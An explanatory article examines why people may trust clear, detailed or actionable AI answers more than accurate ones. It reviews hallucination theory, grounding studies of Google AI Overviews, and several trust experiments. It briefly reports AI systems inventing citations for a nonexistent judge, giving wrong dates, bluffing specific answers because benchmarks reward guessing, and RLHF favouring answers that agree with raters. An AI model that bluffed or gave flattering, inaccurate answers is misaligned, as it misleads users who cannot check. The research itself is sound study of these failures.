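# Why people can trust a clear, detailed or actionable AI answer over a more accurate one

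## How trust, usefulness and factual quality differ

Large language models (LLMs) are systems trained on text that generate answers word by word. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that, by Google's own count, these summaries reach more than two billion people. People who ask such a system a question often cannot check the answer and have to judge it partly by how it reads. Several experiments have found that people can trust a clearer, more detailed or more actionable answer as much as a more reliable one, or more. The meaning of this finding depends on how the researchers defined trust and quality, because they use both words for several different things.

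Suppose a resident of an invented town asks: "My parking permit runs out on Friday. How do I renew it, and how long have I got?" (The fees and deadlines below are invented too.) One system returns this:

> Resident permits are renewable through the council until 14 days after expiry, subject to proof of address.

Another returns this, with a link to a page on the council's website:

> You can renew online:
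> 1. Take a photo of a utility bill or bank statement from the last three months.
> 2. Log in to the council's permit page and choose "Renew".
> 3. Pay the £45 fee by card.
>
> You have 30 days after the permit expires, so you can wait for a new bill if you need one.

The council's actual limit is 14 days, and a resident who misses it pays a fine. The detailed answer gets only that limit wrong, while the plain answer contains no errors.

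A reader who knows nothing about parking rules can still see that the detailed answer is better in three ways. It is easier to understand, it gives more specific facts, figures, examples or reasons, and it makes the next step easier to identify. Clarity, detail and actionability are presentation cues, visible features from which readers infer quality, as are length, layout, tone and citations. A resident who assumes that the deadline is probably right because the answer also states the fee is using a heuristic, a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. This shortcut would work well enough with a clerk at the council's desk, but it is much less reliable with an LLM because of how an LLM generates text.

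### Why a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one

In its first stage of training, an LLM learns from a very large body of text which strings of words are likely. It then writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains which mistakes to expect from this. Modern models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. A permit deadline is more like a birthday than a spelling. A model trained on thousands of council web pages will write "You have … days after the permit expires" without error, and the sentence reads equally well with 14, 28 or 30 in the gap. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong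 dates.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting plausible strings into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that almost never wrote errors would therefore sort well. Turn this round, and where sorting is hopeless, errors in writing must follow:

rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

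The sorting test is half valid strings and half errors. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (364 wrong dates for each birthday) and when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

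A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does too little to encourage this, because the tests that developers optimise for give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". Bluffs under this scoring also tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest student would write "sometime in autumn". The scoring therefore encourages some false statements and also the detail that a reader may take as a sign of knowledge. Another part of later training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists RLHF as a separate source of error,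 because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, compares this to moving from a closed-book exam to an open-book one. RAG reduces errors, but the search can fetch the wrong document, and the model can misread even a relevant one. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the legal tool Lexis+ AI credited him with a real case and gave a citation that linked to the actual decision.

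### Three things that studies call quality

Factual accuracy is whether the statements in an answer are true. Grounding is whether a reader can trace them to a source. Coverage is whether the answer deals with everything the question needs. The detailed answer would be grounded but inaccurate if it linked to an old council page, written when residents still had 30 days.

| | Plain answer | Detailed answer |
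|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | All true | Wrong deadline |
| Grounding | No source | The linked page supports the deadline |
| Coverage | Omits the fee and the way to renew | Complete |

The plain answer is therefore more accurate but scores lower on grounding and coverage, so a study that measured only those two would rate the detailed answer higher. Studies can also use the same label but score it differently. The legal study *Hallucination-Free?* counts a partial answer as correct if nothing in it is false, so the plain answer would count as correct. In computer science, an answer is usually considered grounded if it follows its documents, even if they are outdated, but *Hallucination-Free?* requires a source that actually applies. It also labels a true statement "misgrounded" if the citation does not support it, so the plain answer would be misgrounded if it linked to the council's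 rules for visitors' permits.

In one test, Google's AI Overviews became more accurate, but their links fully supported correct answers less often. For the New York Times, the startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for, and Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which can also make mistakes. If the checker erred about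 equally in both rounds, these problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the direction of change. Some answers were also false even though the system had found the right page. For example, it found the website that lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame but claimed there was no record of his induction.

Xu and colleagues tested only grounding. They split AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 separate claims, used a model to compare each with the pages the Overview cited, and found 11.0% unsupported. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false. In 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with each other. In the other 7.0%, no page the researchers could retrieve addressed the claim, such as one that the ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival, which may well be true. Climate was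 the lowest-scoring topic, with only 48% of claims supported, mostly because Google took temperatures from a live feed and the cited weather pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them. The researchers also could not read most social media sources. If those sources supported every affected claim, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The study also found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of how faithfully the Overviews reported them.

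Findings that people trusted a "lower quality" answer need to be read with the same care. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked people to choose between two RAG answers. The weaker answer either came from the model's memory without sources or covered a single aspect of the topic, and it contained no deliberately added false statements.

### Trust, reliance and perceived usefulness

Łajewska and Balog separate usefulness from trust. Usefulness is an answer's immediate value for the task, which depends on things like clarity, format and relevance. Trust is the belief that the answer is credible and correct. Someone can find a tidy summary useful for a quick overview but want firmer grounds before making a serious decision. Our resident might find the detailed answer far more useful because it says where to click, yet believe both answers equally. "Perceived usefulness" and "trust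 judgment" are the terms for what people report about each. The distinction is sound, but participants may not keep to it when they fill in a questionnaire. When asked which of two answers they trust more, they may well pick the one that would help them more.

Reliance means adopting an answer or acting on it, whether or not one claims to trust it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and show that chat records reveal little of the attitude. They used a model to classify user replies in 368,644 exchanges where the user had been given a checkable claim or recommendation. A user told that applications close on Friday might ask for the source (checking), reply that the notice gives Monday as the deadline (challenging), or carry on (accepting). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time. The remaining 71.3% doesn't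 measure trust, because it could include users who doubted the answer and looked it up elsewhere without saying so.

In studies that measured both, trust in an AI system was loosely related to acceptance of its answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who reported more trust also accepted more answers, with a correlation of .57, so trust accounted for about a third of the variation in acceptance. The experimenters made 70% of the answers correct and treated 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate. However, a participant who accepted 70% of the answers at random would also meet that target, while accepting about 70% of the wrong ones. The study therefore also examined the wrong answers separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise reports how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept incorrect ones.

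Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer. The resident who renews on day 20 because the detailed answer allowed 30 days has overrelied on it, even if they would say in a survey that they never trust chatbots. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) uses "overtrust" for cases where a wrong suggestion makes a person switch their choice, and "undertrust" for cases where a person keeps a wrong first choice despite correct advice. Although both terms refer to trust, the paper uses them to count behaviour. Other studies ask people how confident they are in answers, then test whether that confidence matches how often the answers are right (calibration) and whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination).

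A sensible person may act on an unchecked answer because checking takes time. In *Trust and Power*, the sociologist Niklas Luhmann treats trust as a way of reducing complexity. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, interpret this as a strategy for making decisions under incomplete information. Someone who doesn't already know a deadline, for example, can spend an hour finding out or trust an answer and get on with the day. Most people seem to trust the answer. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it.

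In a survey of 192 people in German-speaking countries, one participant claimed to trust the information completely if an error would do no harm, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. This participant seems to have meant willingness to act on the information, which depends on what the reader stands to lose even when the chance that the information is true stays the same. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either this willingness or a belief that the information is true, and survey answers probably mix the two meanings as well.

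If people rely on trust when they lack information, their trust doesn't show whether a system deserves it. That depends on the system's reliability, meaning how often its answers are accurate and leave out nothing important. Reliability describes the system's overall record, so even well-placed trust can lead to a mistake in a given case. For example, a resident could reasonably follow a system that is right 95 times in 100 (an invented figure) and still be fined.

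### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that presentation can outweigh accuracy has a strong form, that people prefer the less accurate answer, and a weak form, that trust hardly falls when accuracy does. Suppose 100 residents see both parking answers. If 65 say they trust the detailed, less accurate one more, that supports the strong form. A 50-50 split would support only the weak form. Ratings from two separate groups that each see one answer would also support only the weak form if they averaged 5.5 for the plain answer and 5.4 for the detailed one on a scale from 1 to 7.

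The two answers differ in clarity, detail, actionability and accuracy, so the result would mean that the first three together outweighed whatever sense the 65 residents had of accuracy. It would not mean that they preferred false answers. A cleaner test of the weak form would change only the 30 in the detailed answer to 14 and show each version to a different group. If the ratings are the same, accuracy did not affect trust among those readers. They need not have been careless, since a person who doesn't know the rules and has no time to look them up can't tell which version is accurate.

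Real results of the weak kind can be quite stark. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7 after the AI system had given right or wrong advice. In the three groups, average confidence was 5.80, 5.81 and 5.86 with right advice, and 5.76, 5.59 and 5.70 with wrong advice. The overall difference is statistically detectable, but even the largest of the three gaps is under a quarter of a point. (Confidence in one's own decision is also not quite the same as trust in the system.)

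If only the weak form holds, someone choosing between two systems can learn almost nothing from users' trust ratings about which is more accurate, and needs other evidence. If the strong form holds, users rate the less accurate system as more trustworthy, so collecting more ratings only makes the wrong choice look better supported.

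## Comparing trust in stronger and weaker answers

### Choosing between two answers

The simplest test of the strong form is to show people a better and a weaker answer and ask which they trust more. Łajewska and Balog did this in September 2025 with 30 questions from a public test collection for conversational search. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk read the two responses in random order, with no sources shown, and marked their choice on a five-point scale. Ten people judged each pair, for a total of 300 judgments. They trusted the better response more in 84 of these, or 28%.

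The published counts imply that between 69 and 204 of the other 216 judgments favoured the weaker response, and the rest were ties, favouring neither. The workers judged the same pairs again in a second round, with explanations attached. In that round 69 judgments moved from the weaker response to the better one, so at least 69 must have favoured the weaker response at first. The better response gained 81 judgments, from 84 to 165, so at least 12 of the gains must have come from ties. In the first round, the weaker response beat the better one unless 132 or more of the 300 judgments were ties.

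Łajewska and Balog write that participants "often" favoured the weaker response, which suggests but doesn't establish that they favoured it more often than the better one. It seems safer to conclude that participants didn't reliably favour the better response, because fewer than a third of the judgments went to the one the researchers had designed to be better, regardless of how many were ties.

The workers' written comments give some idea of why. One preferred a response because it named practical resources, which made the advice "more actionable". Another praised clear examples of geographic and economic bias. Łajewska and Balog observed that specific examples often raised trust whether or not they were factual. Breadth affected trust less consistently. One worker liked that a response on a political topic also mentioned the resignation of aides, but another, judging answers to a question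 about meat dishes, did not find a wider view useful. These comments are at best suggestive, because they include only the reasons people could put into words and the experiment did not vary clarity or actionability separately from quality.

"Better" also meant only better grounded or broader, and nobody checked whether the weaker responses were less accurate. For 20 of the 30 questions, the weaker response was weaker because the model had written it from memory. Nothing on the screen showed this in the first round, so a worker who trusted such a response may not have overlooked anything visible. Only the 100 judgments about coverage concerned a flaw that a reader could in principle find in the text, and finding it requires some idea of what is missing. Even identifying which aspects a response did cover was hard, and participants answered a control question about this correctly 425 times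 out of 600.

The study also had only 21 workers, and six of them completed every batch of questions, supplying 180 of the 300 judgments. If several of those six happened to prefer practical advice, the totals would look much the same as if readers in general did.

In the second round, the explanations stated outright what was wrong with the weaker response. Depending on the question, a notice warned that the response had no traceable source, that readers could not reliably check its claims against sources, or that it covered one aspect and might miss others. The better response came with a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, or a note about its breadth. Of the 100 judgments for each type of explanation, 27 switched from the weaker to the better response for explanations about links for individual statements, 23 for those about sources for the whole response,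 and 19 for those about coverage.

The rise from 84 to 165 shows that people can use information about quality when someone gives it to them, but it is little evidence of whether they could have found the flaw themselves. People may also have taken the repeated question, asked after a warning, as a hint to change their answer. It is therefore surprising that 135 judgments, or 45%, still did not favour the better response. Some of these judgments were reasonable. One of the questions was "What do you think is the best Marvel movie?", and one worker commented that subjective questions do not need sources.

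By contrast, programmers who faced a similar choice mostly preferred the human answer. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) ran two separate studies comparing ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In one, they put 517 questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, and checked its answers against the accepted human answers and other references such as official documentation. They found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. In the other, 12 programmers each compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight questions, which produced 56 pairs of ratings. The frequently quoted findings that people preferred ChatGPT 35% of the time and missed its errors 39% of the time come from these 12 programmers.

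The 12 programmers usually preferred the more accurate human answers, choosing them 65% of the time. Ten of them said correctness influenced their preference most. On a scale from 1 to 5, the group rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on average and ChatGPT's 3.21. They also found the human answers more concise, more useful and about as comprehensive.

However, these programmers could check the answers. Each had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions, and could search the web, read documentation and run code. The only restrictions were that they couldn't use Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT. All 12 tested at least part of an answer on their own computers. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a parking permit have no similar way to test the answer.

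In the minority of cases where the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This does not clearly show that they were drawn to errors, because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. If the programmers had ignored correctness altogether, roughly 63% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would still have been wrong. The difference between 63% and 77% rests on about 20 choices. (The exact count is unclear because the published percentages do not convert into whole numbers of the 56 pairs.) At most, the result fits the weak form for the cases in which ChatGPT won, since accuracy does not seem to be what attracted the programmers to those answers.

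In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations sounded logical and were thorough and readable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Four liked its polite and well-structured language, although two others preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". The participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their choices may partly reflect what they already thought of it.

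### Rating one answer at a time

A person who asks a chatbot something usually sees only one answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this situation with medical advice. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, answer them as well. Four physicians graded the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer. The researchers then selected 30 answers with high grades, 30 with low grades and 30 by HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. The journal NEJM AI published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The preprint gives these averages:

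| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Rated valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Length in words | 43.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 |

Shekar and colleagues emphasise that people trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The gap of 0.21 in favour of the AI answers could be due to chance, so it does not prove the strong form. The comparison between the two AI columns is more informative, because the same model wrote both sets of answers in much the same style. Trust was 0.20 lower for the less accurate set, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.16). This supports the weak form, but failing to detect a difference does not show that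 there is none. The high-accuracy answers did better in each of the first five rows of the table, and a larger experiment might well have found a small but real drop in trust.

The physicians' grading gives another reason to expect a small drop. They could mark an answer as accurate ("Yes"), inaccurate or "Maybe", which meant the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one "Yes" and three "Maybe" grades went into the low-accuracy group even though no physician had marked it inaccurate. The group therefore mixes inaccurate answers with ones the physicians were unsure about, and trusting the second kind was not an obvious mistake.

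Those physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. When three of them later graded the doctors' answers, still knowing who had written what, they scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians graded both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect suspicion of AI, and readers can't assume the doctors' answers were more accurate. However, the blind grading covered all 150 questions, and the preprint doesn't report how the 30 low-accuracy answers scored in it.

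Readers found both sets of AI answers significantly easier to understand than the doctors' answers, yet the three sets did not differ detectably in length or on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that estimates readability from the length of words and sentences. The printed examples suggest that the language did differ, although Shekar and colleagues conclude that they had controlled for this. One doctor's advice on taping an athlete's fingers contains a string of typing errors and changes direction in mid-sentence. Another doctor starts by copying out the patient's own question. GPT-3's answers are tidy throughout, a difference the formula doesn't measure.

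A tidier answer can be less informative. Asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor answered no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described how a drainage tube treats it. GPT-3's whole answer was that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. Someone who trusts GPT-3's answer more here isn't responding to detail, since the doctor's answer has more of it. They may find a clean sentence more credible than a cluttered paragraph, but the experiment can't separate the effect of tidiness from that of the other differences between the answers.

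Another experiment weakly suggests that readers noticed some difference in accuracy. Shekar and colleagues told 100 new participants that a doctor, an AI system or a doctor assisted by AI had written all the answers, regardless of who actually had. Crediting a doctor raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers from 4.10 to 4.55 but made no detectable difference to trust in the low-accuracy ones. If readers could not detect quality at all, the label should have raised trust in both. But a detectable effect on only one set of answers is weak evidence that the label affected the two sets differently.

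People have continued to prefer AI-written medical answers since GPT-3. In May 2026, 62 adults imagined that a friend had prostate cancer and wanted help understanding it. For each of five questions, they rated unlabelled answers by a physician, ChatGPT and Claude. Across all ratings, the AI answers averaged 4.16 out of 5 and the physicians' answers averaged 3.62. Of the 62 participants, 51 rated the AI answers higher overall. The gap was smallest for clarity, at 0.26, and largest for whether an answer seemed accurate and based on evidence, at 0.64. Participants tended to find the physicians' answers easy to follow but too brief. They treated numbers, risk estimates and time frames as signs of evidence, and they disliked reassurance that came without a reason.

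Nobody checked the medical accuracy of these answers, so the survey supports neither form of the claim. The chatbots may have earned their higher ratings by being right more often. Readers took detail as evidence of accuracy, and to a greater degree than they found the AI answers clearer. Some, however, complained about unexplained medical jargon in an AI answer. Many also said they would use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment but would want a clinician to confirm anything important, so their high ratings did not mean they were willing to act on the answers.

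Research comparing chatbots with physicians has mostly looked at how they communicate. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. Raters found the AI replies significantly more empathetic in five of six direct comparisons, and the AI replies also tended to be longer. Only two of the ten studies measured trust. This literature contains very little evidence on whether patients can tell good chatbot advice from bad.

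The clearest evidence against both forms comes from *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). In August 2025, they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short AI-written exchanges between a patient and a chatbot, three for each of five complaints: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. For each complaint, two replies gave accurate advice and one gave inaccurate advice. People trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less on a scale from 1 to 7. Age, gender, health literacy and previous use of medical chatbots had no detectable effect.

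(None of the survey statements that Denecke and Gabarron describe mentions trust by name. The statements covered whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether the participant would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion. The "trust" rating is presumably one of these. Willingness to follow the advice averaged about 5.1 for accurate replies and 3.1 for inaccurate ones, which is nearly the same gap.)

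The two-point drop suggests that accuracy has more than a slight effect on trust. But it is an average, and some participants still believed each inaccurate reply. The share who rated an inaccurate reply as accurate ranged from 11% for heartburn to 36% for the headache. Some participants also doubted good advice, and 30% disagreed that one accurate reply about the feverish child was accurate.

Tone and disclaimers mattered less. Readers generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even in replies written to sound tentative. In a pattern that Denecke and Gabarron don't discuss, the five inaccurate replies received the five lowest scores for sounding confident, from 3.9 to 4.3, although three of them were written in a confident tone. All the accurate replies scored 4.8 or more. Perhaps people think advice sounds confident when they already find it convincing. If so, a link between perceived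 confidence and trust would not show that confident wording creates trust. Disclaimers had no consistent relation to whether readers would seek a second opinion. The share who would ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for replies without one.

The two-point drop probably overstates how well people detect errors on their own. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and the inaccurate reply always came second of the three on its complaint. Just before reading the inaccurate advice about chest pain, participants had read accurate advice that raised the possibility of a heart attack and urged a call to the emergency services. This gave them a considerable advantage that a person alone with a chatbot doesn't have. Denecke and Gabarron also judged the replies' accuracy themselves, without asking a clinician to check.

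The inaccurate replies also seem to have differed from the accurate ones in more than accuracy. One reads "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it" and adds that heartburn is never dangerous. This is false, but it is also dismissive and gives the reader nothing to do. Someone who rated it poorly may have noticed the error or may just have wanted more helpful advice. The study could therefore be partly measuring the same preference for actionable answers that appears in the comments Łajewska and Balog collected, although here that preference would have favoured the accurate reply.

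### Why the results differ

In both medical experiments with right and wrong answers, lay people read machine-written advice and rated it one answer at a time. Trust was about 5% of the scale lower for low-accuracy than high-accuracy advice in the study by Shekar and colleagues, and about 33% lower for inaccurate than accurate advice in the one by Denecke and Gabarron. Much of this gap could be due to differences in how visible the errors were, what the readers already knew, and whether they had another answer to compare.

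The best-supported explanation is that some errors are easier to notice than others. The inaccurate reply that the fewest people believed was about heartburn, and its blunt "never" is the sort of claim that makes readers suspicious even without medical training. The most widely believed one attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. A sensible friend might say the same, and nothing in the wording reveals the mistake. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers, some of which physicians considered debatable, were presumably more like the headache reply than the heartburn one.

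Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people's ability to spot bad advice depends on the complaint. People know that chest pain and fever in a child can be dangerous, they argue, so false reassurance stands out, while advice about rashes and heartburn is easier to misjudge. Their own figures don't fit this explanation well. 77% of participants disagreed that the bad advice about heartburn was accurate, the highest share for any complaint, while the 42% who disagreed for chest pain was among the lowest. How a reply is wrong may matter more than its subject, but the study can't separate the two because it used only one inaccurate reply per complaint.

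The same explanation works for the programmers. When Kabir and colleagues classified the mistakes in ChatGPT's code, only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer usually flags immediately. Far more involved faulty logic (48%) or the wrong use of existing software functions (39%). Code with these mistakes looks normal, and the faults may appear only when someone runs it with the right input or reads the documentation. In more than half of its wrong answers, ChatGPT also misunderstood the question. One person asked how three settings that control access to parts of a program differ, and ChatGPT replied with long definitions of related concepts. Every statement in such an answer can be true, so checking each fact would not expose the problem. Kabir and colleagues noticed that participants often missed errors when checking would have meant running the code or reading long documentation.

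If users' ratings depend on how visible an error is, an operator who finds that wrong answers get lower ratings learns that the system makes some obvious mistakes and that users notice them. The operator can't tell from this how often the system makes mistakes that look plausible.

Prior knowledge should matter for the same reason, since it helps people notice errors they would otherwise miss. A resident who was once fined for renewing a permit on day 20 will notice that "30 days" in the invented parking answer is wrong, however neatly the steps are set out. One worker in Łajewska and Balog's experiment, who knew nothing about a topic, said they saw no real difference between the responses and trusted them equally. Another said they were certain from personal knowledge that one response was correct, and marked the other down because it could not be verified.

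The measurements give weaker support than the anecdotes for the idea that knowledge helps people judge answers. Łajewska and Balog did not test their workers' knowledge. Kabir and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each topic and found no significant link between familiarity and overlooking errors, but with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one. Denecke and Gabarron found no link between health literacy and trust, but they tested only whether more literate people trusted the chatbot's advice more or less overall. Knowledge should make people trust right advice more and wrong advice less, which could leave their average trust unchanged, and the analysis did not test for this. They also measured literacy with a single question about how confident people felt, and people who feel confident about health information may not be good at judging it.

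The effect of seeing two answers instead of one is harder to assess, because comparison may favour either the accurate answer or the better-presented one, depending on whether the reader can check them. A reader who sees only the detailed parking answer has no reason to doubt it. A reader who also sees the plain one will notice the conflict between 30 days and 14, and know that at least one answer is wrong. If they can look up the rule, they will probably do so and end up trusting the accurate answer. If they can't, they have to decide some other way, and the fee, the steps and the link all favour the wrong one.

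The paired experiments are consistent with this. Kabir's programmers could check the answers and mostly chose the more accurate one. Four of the 12 said they had also compared the two answers to see which made more sense. The crowd workers could not see any sources when picking the more trustworthy response, and they chose the better one only 28% of the time. Their paired responses may not have conflicted, since a response that covers one aspect of a topic can agree with everything in a broader one. Comparing such a pair draws attention to differences in style and examples without exposing a mistake. The prostate cancer survey may show the same effect, because a physician's short answer looks even shorter beside two long chatbot answers.

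Among the single-answer experiments, trust fell most where readers could compare answers. Denecke and Gabarron's participants saw each inaccurate reply straight after an accurate one, while Shekar's saw a random mixture of questions. But the experiments also differ in their errors, models and participants, and none varied only whether readers could compare answers. Researchers could easily test this by showing the inaccurate reply about eye strain to one group before any other advice on headaches, and to a second group straight after the accurate reply. Denecke and Gabarron's participants all saw it after the accurate reply, and 36% believed it. If clearly more of the first group believed it, much of the two-point drop in trust would be due to the order of the questions.

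## Why readers judge accuracy by presentation

A resident who can't look up the permit rules can't tell whether the 30-day deadline is right, but they can see that the detailed answer is clear and specific. In their experience, people who explain a process that well usually know the rules, so they accept the deadline.

Psychologists studied heuristics like this one decades before LLMs existed, often by giving students arguments to read and measuring how much their opinions changed. Changing an opinion is not the same as trusting an answer, but both require readers to decide whether to accept someone else's claim.

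### Two theories of when people use shortcuts

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, set out in 1980, covers two ways people judge a message. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) describes systematic processing as reading closely and thinking the arguments through. Heuristic processing means noticing something easy to judge, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments, and applying a rule learned from experience, such as "argument length equals argument strength".

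People prefer the easier method, but they also want a certain level of confidence (the model's "sufficiency threshold") before they settle on a judgment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident wants to be 60% sure of the deadline because the fine is small. If the tidy steps raise their confidence from 40% to 65%, they stop there. If the fine were large, they might want to be 95% sure, and the same steps would leave them 30 points short. They would then look for better evidence, provided they had time and knew where to look.

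Low motivation and low ability therefore lead readers to take shortcuts for different reasons. Readers who don't much care accept a cue because it is good enough, while those who care a great deal but lack knowledge or time use it because they have nothing better. Telling people to read more carefully might help unmotivated readers but would do little for those who lack knowledge or time.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986) make similar predictions in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" is how carefully a person thinks about the arguments. People on the "central route" change their minds because of the arguments' merits, while people on the "peripheral route" respond to a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker or the number of arguments. Cues matter more when people are less motivated or less able to think carefully. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions based on cues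 to fade sooner and to predict behaviour less well. If that holds for chatbots, a reader persuaded by an answer's polish may report high trust in the answer but not act on it.

According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive, while their theory allows people to use both methods at once. This may overstate the contrast, since Petty and Cacioppo describe elaboration as a continuum. If people can do both, a cue can influence even a careful reader. In an experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran, participants read a description of a new answering machine that supposedly came from either the magazine *Consumer Reports* or a leaflet from the discount chain Kmart. When participants believed their opinion would count, strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones, but when the description mixed strong and weak arguments, the supposed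 source influenced what they thought about the machine itself. An AI answer on an unfamiliar subject can be as hard to assess as the mixed description, so a polished layout might lead a careful reader to interpret it generously. That is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied the source and not the layout.

Neither theory implies that clearer text always earns more trust. Petty and Cacioppo list comprehensibility among the factors that determine whether people can evaluate a message. A resident who already knows about the 14-day limit will probably spot the mistake faster in a short list than in a page of council prose. Clarity should therefore raise trust mainly among people who can't judge the content, and could lower trust in a wrong answer among people who can.

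The early evidence for these theories is weaker than later summaries suggest. In the first of two experiments in Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, students read two or six arguments for a proposal, such as changing the university's terms. The arguments came from an administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Some students expected to discuss the proposal later, and others expected to discuss something else. Reading six arguments instead of two shifted opinions by about 1.7 more points on a 15-point scale in the first group and about 0.8 in the second. A likable administrator added about 0.6 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Chaiken predicted this pattern, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for either effect.

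Her second experiment, with 80 students, gave better support. Students with little personal stake changed their opinion by 4.68 points after one argument from a likable speaker, but by 2.18 after five from an unlikable one. Students with more at stake changed theirs slightly more after the unlikable speaker's five arguments (3.73 points) than after the likable speaker's one (2.78). This smaller difference could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two groups was statistically significant.

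### Clarity and the feeling of ease

Clarity may also affect belief more directly, without readers inferring that a clear writer is knowledgeable. Several experiments have found that statements seem truer when they are easier to take in, a quality psychologists call "processing fluency". Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half of which were false, on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

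The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a later experiment of the same kind. High colour contrast made the statements faster to read, but people were no more likely to judge them true. After combining these results with published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

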